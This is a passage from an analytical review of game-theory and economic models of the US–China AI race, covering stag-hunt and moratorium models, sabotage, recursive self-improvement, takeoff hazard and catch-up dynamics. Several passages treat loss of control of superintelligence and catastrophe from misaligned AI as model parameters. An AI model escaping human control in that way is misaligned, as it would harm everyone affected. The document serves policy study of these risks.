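where $m_i$ is its own AI capability, $m_j$ is its rival's and $\psi$ is a positive weight. They assume that work on alignment, which keeps AI acting as people intend, slows the growth of capability. Each country then cuts alignment to the lowest level it can get away with. Catalini and colleagues leave the danger of misaligned AI out of the formula because they see it as a prospective risk, while defeat by a rival is an immediate one.

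In this formula, the countries race because each gains 1 from every extra unit of its own capability and has no reason to stop. The weight $\psi$ doesn't cause the racing, because a country controls only its own capability and the value of an extra unit doesn't depend on $\psi$.

The value of $\psi$ does determine whether the countries regret racing. Suppose restraint would leave both at capability 6 and racing would take both to 10. If $\psi$ is 0.5, each gets 3 from mutual restraint and 5 from mutual racing, so both prefer the race. Game theorists call this deadlock. Judged by the countries' own payoffs, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if $\psi$ is above 1. At 1.5, for example, mutual restraint gives each −3 and mutual racing gives each −5.

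Relative power matters more once a shared catastrophe counts too. Suppose each country in RAND's model subtracts $\psi$ times its rival's payoff from its own. Accelerating alone now helps it twice, by improving its own prospects and by worsening its rival's. The catastrophe also hurts it less on balance, because the rival suffers as well. In the example above, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma only when the shared cost exceeds

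$$16 \times \frac{1+\psi}{1-\psi}.$$

| Weight on the rival's payoff ($\psi$) | Shared cost needed to end the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 48 |
| 0.8 | 144 |
| 1 | no cost is large enough |

At a weight of 1, a government cares only about the gap between the two countries, so it is indifferent to a disaster that ruins both equally. Probably no government thinks this way about its own destruction. The assumption is more plausible for smaller disasters, such as a wave of cyberattacks from which both countries would recover.

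President Trump and Chinese state media each treated a slowdown as a gain for the other side, which is some evidence that governments care about relative power. But governments also say such things to improve their bargaining position, and neither reaction helps distinguish a weight of 0.3 from one of 0.9.

### The case for a stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies to two people who think an agreement is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms control equilibrium would be extremely unstable, because a country could too easily break out of it and reach superintelligence first. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that mutual deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was well above 50%.

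The essay's model has four ingredients. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth $W$, and losing to such an AI is worth $-W$. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides get $D$, a large negative number, and this happens with probability $q$. If nobody builds superintelligence, both get zero. Building alone is then worth $(1-q)W + qD$, which is less than zero when

$$q > \frac{W}{W + |D|}.$$

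Above this threshold the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's 50% is correct only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

As the essay points out, how bad it is to lose the race does not affect the threshold, but it does affect how much trust an agreement needs. Take $W = 1$ and $D = -9$. If the chance of doom is 11%, just above the threshold, each side must be about 90% sure that the other will hold back before it makes sense to do the same. If the chance is 20%, being 44% sure is enough, but that rises to 71% if losing is five times as bad as winning is good. A danger just above the threshold therefore makes an agreement possible in principle but very fragile.

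The essay's evidence on $q$ comes mainly from the heads of the labs. Amodei and Musk have put the chance of doom at 10% or more, and Hassabis has called it "probably non-negligible". But an agreement between states depends on what governments believe. Trump has called AI risks a hoax, and in the essay's model, a president who puts $q$ near zero faces a prisoner's dilemma. The essay notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but says it is hard to know what to make of this.

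The ratio of $D$ to $W$ is also open to dispute. One reader replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to keep them from dying of old age might value winning far more than the essay assumes.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much darker conclusion that the prospect of a worse catastrophe would not make a country more reluctant to deploy AGI. In its model, waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, just as it would not for a player in a stag hunt who is certain that its rival will race. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, waiting keeps the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the more a country must stand to gain before it strikes first. The paper's conclusion depends on the assumption that one country's restraint leaves the danger unchanged, and an agreement that restrained both countries would make that assumption false.

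In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the website Just Security, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. But a state can choose only its own restraint, and whether that is rational depends on the game. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, restraint is not rational for either state. In a stag hunt, it is rational for a state that trusts the other enough. The harmony case, where a second racer adds so much danger that joining the race is not worthwhile, is the only one in which restraint is the best choice whatever the other state does.

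Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), also see a stag hunt between the US and China. In their version, the reward for cooperating includes gains from commerce and avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating the threat from the other side. The two countries could get much of that without slowing AI, so their argument supports talks more directly than it supports a pause.

### When a moratorium would serve both sides

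The models above treat the two players as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one to be ahead and ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition until superintelligence is safe. Their model has four variables:

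- **Capability gap** ($\Delta$): the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- **Winner's advantage** ($W$): how much better it is to win safely than to lose safely, from 0 to 1.
- **Cost of uncontrolled AI** ($C$): the harm from losing control of superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of a safe win.
- **Technological uncertainty** ($\sigma$): how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less the capability gap decides who wins.

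If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$. A state that races against a pausing rival improves its odds, but racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause as well when

$$C \geq \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1 - e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right)(1 - P) - 1,$$

where $P$ is its own chance of winning if both make the same choice. If the rival races, the state still does better to pause when

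$$C \geq \frac{0.85\,W}{0.15}\left(e^{0.15/\sigma} - 1\right)(1 - P) - 1.$$

Suppose $W$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. For two states that are exactly level, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The table compares this case with a gap of 0.2, at which the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Cost of uncontrolled AI ($C$) | Level rivals | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|
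| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the outcome in which only the leader pauses "Subversion". As in chicken, one side races and the other yields, but here the capability gap determines who yields. The leader will probably win even if it pauses, so it has little reason to accept a 15% risk. The follower will probably lose either way, but racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from about 12% to 38%. A clear lead therefore removes the need for trust at some levels of danger, but at others only the leader pauses.

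Greater uncertainty favours restraint. For level rivals, doubling $\sigma$ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing the winner's advantage also lowers them.

The model's most generous assumption is that pausing removes the danger completely. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is certain to be safe. If pausing only reduced the risk, it would be worth less, so $C$ would have to be higher to justify it.

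The evidence for the 15% figure is also weak. Roussel and colleagues base it partly on a survey in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, but the survey did not estimate how much danger a state adds by racing instead of pausing. If racing carried a risk of 5% and its speed advantage shrank to match, as the model assumes, mutual restraint between level rivals would become stable at a cost of 2.9 instead of 1.6.

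Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the cost as high. They point to open letters, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that governments have since set up. This evidence suggests growing concern, but safety institutes are cheap to fund, and funding one does not show that a government would give up a chance at technological supremacy.

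### Sabotage and unequal deals

Countries have options besides restraint and racing. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models the race between the US and China as a series of interactions that include sabotage. In the initial single-round game, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

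Repetition makes matters worse, which is surprising because players who meet repeatedly can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. Such threats become ineffective if a breakthrough or a first strike could leave the victim unable to retaliate.

Root's result also depends on sabotage doing the attacker more good than harm. A cyberattack on a rival's data centres might delay the rival by only a few weeks, or it might provoke retaliation that outweighs the benefit. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience would directly reduce the payoff from sabotage, because an attack that does little damage gains the attacker little.

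Nearly all these arguments assume that both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could increase strategic stability. If faster development made both countries safer, $P$ could exceed $R$, and the countries would face no dilemma.

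Restraint may also be worth less to one side than to the other. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. In the stag hunt at the start of this section, mutual restraint was worth 6 to each player and racing alone was worth 5. If the follower valued a deal that kept it in second place at only 4, it would race whatever the leader did. The leader would expect this and race too, although it would have kept to the deal if the follower had. Salib therefore thinks the US must be ready to threaten China with throttling to encourage a mutual deal. If China believed the threat, it would have less reason to race. The US could also offer terms that let China narrow the gap, which would make restraint worth more to China but less to the US.

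## How AI that speeds up AI research changes a race

In the games of restraint and racing, each player chooses its speed. But AI, unlike a missile, can help build its own successor, so an AI race may speed up even if nobody decides to go faster. How much it speeds up depends on a few feedback loops and the limits that weaken them.

### The loops and their limits

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research loop in which better AI does more research work, as if the lab had hired more and faster staff, and that work produces better AI. The paper, some of whose authors work at OpenAI and Anthropic, concentrates on software because a lab can put a better model to work on research almost at once. AI can also help design better chips, but factories and data centres take years to build.

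In a second feedback loop, a better model earns more revenue, which buys more compute (chips, data centres and electricity), which trains a better model. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) collects figures from a Financial Times story of the same name. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose 38%, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. OpenAI's passed $40 billion after a new model revived its sales. But customers also care about price, as the headline suggests, so the lab with the best model won't necessarily earn the most money to spend on chips.

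This loop could extend beyond the labs. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues argue that abundant AI could greatly boost other technologies and the production of goods and services. A richer economy can then pay for more compute.

The third loop is fear between states. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, map it in a causal loop diagram, a chart of which quantities raise or lower which others. They define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. When a rival's AI looks threatening, a government directs more AI chips, electricity, water and skilled workers to its own AI effort. The rival then feels threatened and does the same. Either side may also try to damage the other's supplies. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's targeting of data centres with drones.

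Each of these supplies also limits AI's growth. For example, as AI grows, demand for electricity exceeds capacity, and the shortage prompts investment that adds capacity only after a delay. Growth continues until the next shortage if the new capacity arrives in time, but otherwise it stalls, and a country with plenty of chips may be unable to power them. Clancy and Naugle therefore expect AI capability to follow an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off, though foreign supplies can postpone the plateau.

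Their model has no numbers, so it cannot show how high the plateau is. It also leaves out better training methods that would get more from the same chips, which are a large part of the research loop. The usual equation for that loop includes better methods but leaves out the chips and the power.

### When growth accelerates and when it fades

Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little compute it needs to reach a given ability, and let $E$ be the amount of research work. Economists who study innovation often assume that

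$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra research work speeds up progress. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder further improvement becomes as the easy ideas run out. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

With a fixed human workforce and a positive $\beta$, growth slows as $A$ rises. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $E = nA$ for some constant $n$. The growth rate becomes

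$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = n^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

As software improves, growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, stays steady if the two are equal, and fades if $\lambda$ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, called the returns to research effort, with the threshold at 1.

The table shows what different values would mean if $\beta$ were 1 and the first doubling of software quality took 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues take the 4.5-month figure from recent estimates of progress in training efficiency.

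| Returns to research ($r$) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Effect on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 123% | Halves in 19 months |
| 1.0 | 100% | Stays the same |
| 1.2 | 87% | Rises tenfold in 31 months |
| 1.4 | 76% | Rises tenfold in 17 months |
| 1.9 | 54% | Rises tenfold in 9 months |

The returns also determine how much a head start matters. Suppose two labs follow the same path three months apart and nothing leaks between them. At first the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as the follower's. If $r$ is 1, the ratio stays at 1.6. If $r$ is 1.4, the ratio grows to 11 by the time the leader's pace has risen tenfold, although the follower is still three months behind. If $r$ is 0.7, the ratio shrinks to 1.3 over about the same period.

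Even with $r$ below 1, the first lab to automate its research could get a large burst of progress. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in research work would immediately make progress ten times as fast, and progress would then begin to slow. Chan and colleagues calculate that a single developer would already have enough compute to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers if expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than today's models.

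The best available estimates of $r$ come from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues report. Its central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the underlying parameters gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. Chan and colleagues use these values to calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

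The 90% intervals for these estimates are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with growth that fades. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when labs were adding compute very quickly, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from chips. But most estimates leave out gains made after a model's initial training, which would raise $r$. Ho and Whitfill also measured the number of researchers only roughly, by counting the people who published papers in each field.

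The equation also breaks down if run for long enough. With an $r$ of 1.4, the pace rises tenfold in 17 months, and less than two months later software quality becomes infinite. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, since some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, so forecasting a tenfold acceleration goes far beyond the evidence.

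The starting pace is also uncertain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That means training efficiency doubled about every nine months, and starting from that pace would make every time in the table twice as long. This measure is narrow, though, and they say a fuller one would include what the models can do.

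### Is compute a bottleneck?

AI researchers, human or artificial, also need compute to test their ideas, and the argument so far has ignored this. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half on running experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. A further tenfold improvement raises that to just under 2. Economists call inputs like research labour and compute complements, because more of one adds little without more of the other.

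So the research loop can be strong at first and weaken later, even if AI keeps improving. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same idea to tasks that only humans can do. In its model, more efficient AI gets more research from the same compute, while more capable AI shrinks the share of tasks left to humans. If the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research, extra efficiency adds little, and progress depends mainly on how fast AI learns to do those tasks.

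The dispute about compute is mainly over how large useful experiments must be. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. In that case, better algorithms would let a lab do more with each chip, but useful experiments would grow by the same factor, so the lab could run no more of them than before. If small experiments can predict what will work at large scale, compute limits progress much less. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do so, but some methods show their value only at scale. Chan and colleagues consider the question open.

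In the contest between the US and China, how much chip controls can achieve depends partly on whether AI research is limited by the chips needed to run experiments. If it is, the country with more chips keeps its advantage even after both have automated research. If it isn't, a country with fewer chips could still accelerate sharply once its AI is good enough to automate research.

Data and training time also limit progress. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028, though models can learn from their own attempts in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. A large training run can take three months or more, and extra researchers do not shorten it.

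Cunningham and colleagues combine the loops and limits in one calculation. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so a single weak link can keep the loop weak. For instance, if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises AI capability by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.8%, the loop has a strength of 0.4. Growth accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the loops that lead back to algorithmic progress add up to more than 1.

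They then check whether AI has reached that point. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived and is rising. This is consistent with an $r$ above 1, because $r$ describes a future in which AI does all the research. Two of them, in a 2026 note for the AI evaluation group METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

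*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the reproduction number, a measure from the study of epidemics, to AI. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. Fast progress would not show that a lab had crossed this threshold, since the lab might simply be good at research. A lab could also cross it before anyone noticed an acceleration.

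### Adding the research loop to an arms race

Richardson's equations, in which each side arms in response to the other, already contain the fear loop. The research loop needs one more term. Let $x$ and $y$ be two rivals' levels of AI capability, and let $f$ be the amount by which each unit of a side's own AI speeds up its further growth. With invented numbers and identical rivals, each side then follows

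$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - (a - f)x + g,$$

with $x$ and $y$ swapped for the rival. Both settle at

$$x^* = \frac{g}{a - f - k},$$

as long as $a$ is larger than $f + k$. Take a drag of $a = 1$, a reaction of $k = 0.5$ and a standing motive of $g = 10$.

| Research loop ($f$) | Level at which each side settles | Years to close half the gap to that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 3.5 |
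| 0.5 | never settles | – |

At $f = 0.5$, two rivals that start level each add 10 a year indefinitely, and at higher values of $f$ their growth accelerates. The drag of 1 outweighs either the research feedback or the reaction to the rival alone, but the two together cancel it. A reaction that was harmless between countries buying ordinary weapons could therefore be destabilising between countries building AI.

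A research loop in only one country can raise the level in both. If the loop has a strength of 0.6 in the first country and zero in the second, the first settles at 100. The second settles at 60, three times its level without the first country's loop, and builds more only because its rival has. If the first country's loop reaches 0.75, neither country settles.

A race can accelerate without limit even if neither side pulls ahead. With these numbers, any initial gap between two identical rivals closes unless $f$ exceeds 1.5, because the side that is behind reacts more strongly to its rival than the leader does. At $f = 0.6$, both sides accelerate without limit while the gap between them closes.

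Now suppose that $f$ starts at 0.6 but has diminishing returns, so that it weakens as capability grows and would halve by $x = 100$. Capability then accelerates at first and settles at about 69, much like the S-shaped curve that Clancy and Naugle expect. This is still more than three times the level without a research loop, so even a loop that eventually fades can leave both sides with far more powerful AI than they would have built without it.

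### Li Gan's takeoff model

None of these equations includes the chance that the AI itself causes a disaster. The economist Li Gan adds it in a model of the takeoff period, the time between two milestones. At the first, AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and at the second it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures capability, $F$, on a scale from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. It grows at the rate

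$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \varphi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $K$ is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and $x$ is now the share spent on making AI more capable. Gan sets $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. The function $\varphi(F)$ represents the research loop by making the same compute ten times as productive at the end of the takeoff period as at the start.

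A lab at full speed spends half its compute on capability research and 5% on safety, and finishes in 18 months. Switching off each source of acceleration in the equation shows how much it contributes to that speed.

| | Compute doubles every six months | Compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | 18 months | 32 months |
| AI does not speed up research | 30 months | 81 months |

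The research loop and the growth of compute matter about equally, and much of the effect of each comes from amplifying the other. Together they make capability advance 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. A lab therefore takes about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only 3 more to reach the top.

Growing compute also makes attempts to slow down less effective. If a lab cuts its research share from 50% to 25%, the takeoff period lengthens only from 18 months to about 22, because the lab has more compute by the time it reaches each level. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the labs do. The model therefore leaves out the revenue loop and the fear loop, and a race that drew in more money as it progressed would move faster than the model predicts.

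The hazard at any moment is

$$\text{hazard} = \left[h(F) + m(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}.$$

The first term is the danger of using AI of a given capability. The second is the danger of training stronger AI whose properties nobody yet knows. This second danger grows with speed. Both fall as safety knowledge, $S$, builds up. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by nearly two thirds. Half of this learning happens even without dedicated compute.

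Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of AI capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the risks at each level. In Gan's calibration, the first effect is usually larger. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, slowing down would only increase the danger.

Gan adds up the hazard over the takeoff period to get the chance of a catastrophe. If the total is $H$, the probability is $1 - e^{-H}$. At full speed $H$ is 1.39, which gives 75%. Three quarters of that hazard falls in the upper half of the capability scale, which a lab at full speed crosses in the last three months. Safety research at the normal rate lowers the hazard by less than a quarter in that time. In this model, then, the research loop is dangerous largely because it moves the lab through the most hazardous capability levels too quickly for safety research to lower the hazard much.

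Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fits the model to reproduce them rather than estimating them. The value of safety research comes from the same scenario, in which government limits on risk cut the probability to about 40%. Gan reproduces that figure with a 12-month pause. Gan also assumes the tenfold gain in research productivity and the growth of compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same baseline and adds a second country.

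Other forecasts differ widely. In the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, the median takeoff period is 9 to 18 months and the 90th percentile is 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the version. Surveys of AI researchers give median catastrophe probabilities of 5 to 10%. The survey questions are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff, so Gan expects the probability in the race model to be higher, and also tries 25% as a cautious lower value.

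### What the labs measured in 2026

Gan's takeoff period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and the labs have begun to publish figures on how close they are to that point. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their compute. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the first of Anthropic's own results. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

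The share of research that AI does differs from the resulting gain in speed. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the lab would finish only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work to double the lab's speed, and 90% to increase it tenfold. Anthropic's experience is consistent with this. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company found its research significantly faster with AI but did not believe it was yet moving twice as fast.

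Judgement is part of what remains for human researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If that trend continues, choosing the next step may not hold back automation for long, although it is one of the tasks people most expected to do so.

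In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often AI agents completed whole tasks. Udinmwen (2026) summarised the results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without help, agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code for inference (running finished models).

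Success rates on single tasks overstate what agents can do alone on a long project. An agent with an independent 79% chance of success on each task would complete a project of ten such tasks in a row only 9% of the time. At 46%, it would almost never finish. People can repair the failures, but then the project's pace depends on how quickly people find them.

The weakness in inference code matters particularly for the research loop. More efficient inference is the most direct way to enlarge an AI workforce, since it lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In the research equation, $E$ grows in step with $A$ only if AI can make that kind of improvement, and in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the coding it requires.

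## Catching up, overtaking and the cost of slowing down alone

A lab or country whose AI speeds up its research may gain a lead over its rivals. How cautious it can then be depends on whether they give up, keep chasing or overtake it. Economists studied these possibilities in the 1980s using models of patent races, in which several firms pay for research but only the first to make the discovery gets the patent.

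### When a small lead ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed why a firm slightly behind in a patent race may not find it worthwhile to carry on, even though its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. In the paper's simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has spent on research. One firm working alone would make a profit, but if two firms both carried on until the discovery, each would expect a loss.

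The follower then gives up immediately, however small the leader's head start. As a firm gains experience, its prospects improve until continuing is worthwhile even against a competitor. The leader reaches that point first, and the follower never starts because it can foresee that it would then have to quit.

A follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can overtake the leader. This can happen when research has several stages, because the follower may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader. It can also happen when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay.

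Suppose two firms are racing for a prize of 100. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step at a cost of 5, or sprint two steps at a cost of 20, and neither sees the other's move until the period ends. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and they share the prize if they are level. A leader with one step to go would take a single step if it were alone, but a follower with two steps to go could sprint and draw level. In equilibrium, the follower gives up with 70% probability and otherwise sprints, while the leader sprints with 60% probability to avoid being caught. A follower that is two steps behind the leader always gives up.

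The sooner a follower learns of the leader's progress, the smaller the gap at which it drops out. Secrecy therefore keeps followers in the race. Fudenberg and Koh found that it also makes an agreed slowdown harder to sustain.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winning firm in a race to a finishing line often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, with any effect of competition confined to the first stage. When they added technological uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. In Richardson's equations, by contrast, the side with fewer arms reacts more strongly. If AI labs behave like the firms in the 1987 model, helping a follower to draw closer would speed up both sides.

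AI differs from a patent race because the runner-up still earns revenue, which gives it less reason to quit. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes models as increasingly interchangeable. The top model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025, and in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, were Chinese.

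Followers also sometimes leapfrog the leader. In Lawfare's example, Google published the transformer architecture in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to take the lead. Discouraging one follower would not end the chase if China has dozens of strong labs, as Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan assumes a follower that never gives up. It advances by its own research at speed $a$ and by diffusion, which closes a share $\delta$ of the capability gap $G$ each month. If the leader halts, the gap changes at the rate

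$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(a + \delta G).$$

Starting from a gap of $G_0$, the gap after $t$ months is

$$G(t) = G_0\,e^{-\delta t} - \frac{a}{\delta}\left(1 - e^{-\delta t}\right).$$

The follower draws level when the gap reaches zero, which gives the catch-up time:

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right).$$

The raw lead is the number of months by which the follower trails while both move at the same pace. Dividing the gap $G_0$ by that pace, $\delta G_0 + a$, gives a raw lead of $\frac{G_0}{\delta G_0 + a}$ months. With any diffusion, the raw lead is shorter than the catch-up time, because diffusion weakens as the follower has less left to copy.

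With a raw lead of six months, and capability measured in months of progress at the old pace, the gap is 6 and the follower's speed is 1. If 0.2 of that speed comes from the follower's own research and 0.8 from diffusion, $\delta$ is about 0.13.

| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Follower's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
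| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

A six-month lead therefore lasts twelve months. Amodei's calculation that an eight-month lead allows eight months of caution is correct only if the follower copies nothing from the leader.

The two times in this example come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. Gan uses these two judgements to infer how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, a share nobody has measured directly. If catching up takes twelve months, the share would be 94% for a raw lead of four months and 58% for a raw lead of eight months. Gan's full model, in which research also accelerates, gives 81% at the start.

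### Slowing down without losing the lead

Now suppose the leader slows to a speed $\nu$ (the Greek letter nu) instead of halting. The gap changes at the rate $\nu - a - \delta G$ and moves towards

$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}.$$

If $\nu$ is at least as large as $a$, the follower never overtakes. Diffusion alone cannot carry it past the leader, since diffusion stops when there is no gap left. If $\nu$ is smaller than $a$, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches the end of the race first. With the numbers above:

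| Leader's speed, compared with before | Gap in the long run | Catch-up time if the leader then halts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 12 months |
| 50% | 2.3 | 7 months |
| 25% | 0.4 | 2 months |
| 10% | Follower overtakes after 16 months | – |

A leader can keep its lead and still lose most of its time to react. But if the leader slows to half speed, the gap stabilises, which means the follower has also slowed to half speed. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that American restraint would slow Chinese companies by leaving them with weaker models to imitate and fewer advances to steal.

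A small slowdown barely matters in this model. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the effect of concrete safety proposals at perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If safety rules slowed the leader by 2%, its six-month lead would shrink by less than a week.

A lead can also grow back. If the leader in the example halts for a year and then resumes its old speed, the gap is back to 4.8 months a year later, because the follower's own research is much slower. In Gan's full model, even a leader that paused for 36 months would lose first place only for a while, and would still be the first to complete the takeoff period, in month 40. Its compute keeps growing during the pause, while the follower gets no more help from diffusion once it is in front. The danger of such a long pause is what the rival might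 do while it has the better AI.

In that model, at equal capability, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. Research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so the leader can match the follower's speed by using 0.86% of its compute for research, compared with 50% at full speed. That would stretch the takeoff period from 18 months to almost four years. Keeping the lead is therefore a weak constraint on how far the US could slow down, and the danger from the follower's own AI is a much tighter one.

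### How caution at home can raise the global risk

In Gan's simulations, the follower races at full speed and builds up safety knowledge half as fast as a leader at full speed. Either country's AI can cause a catastrophe that destroys both, and the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period. If the leader slows down, its own AI becomes safer, but the follower's AI has more time to reach dangerous levels.

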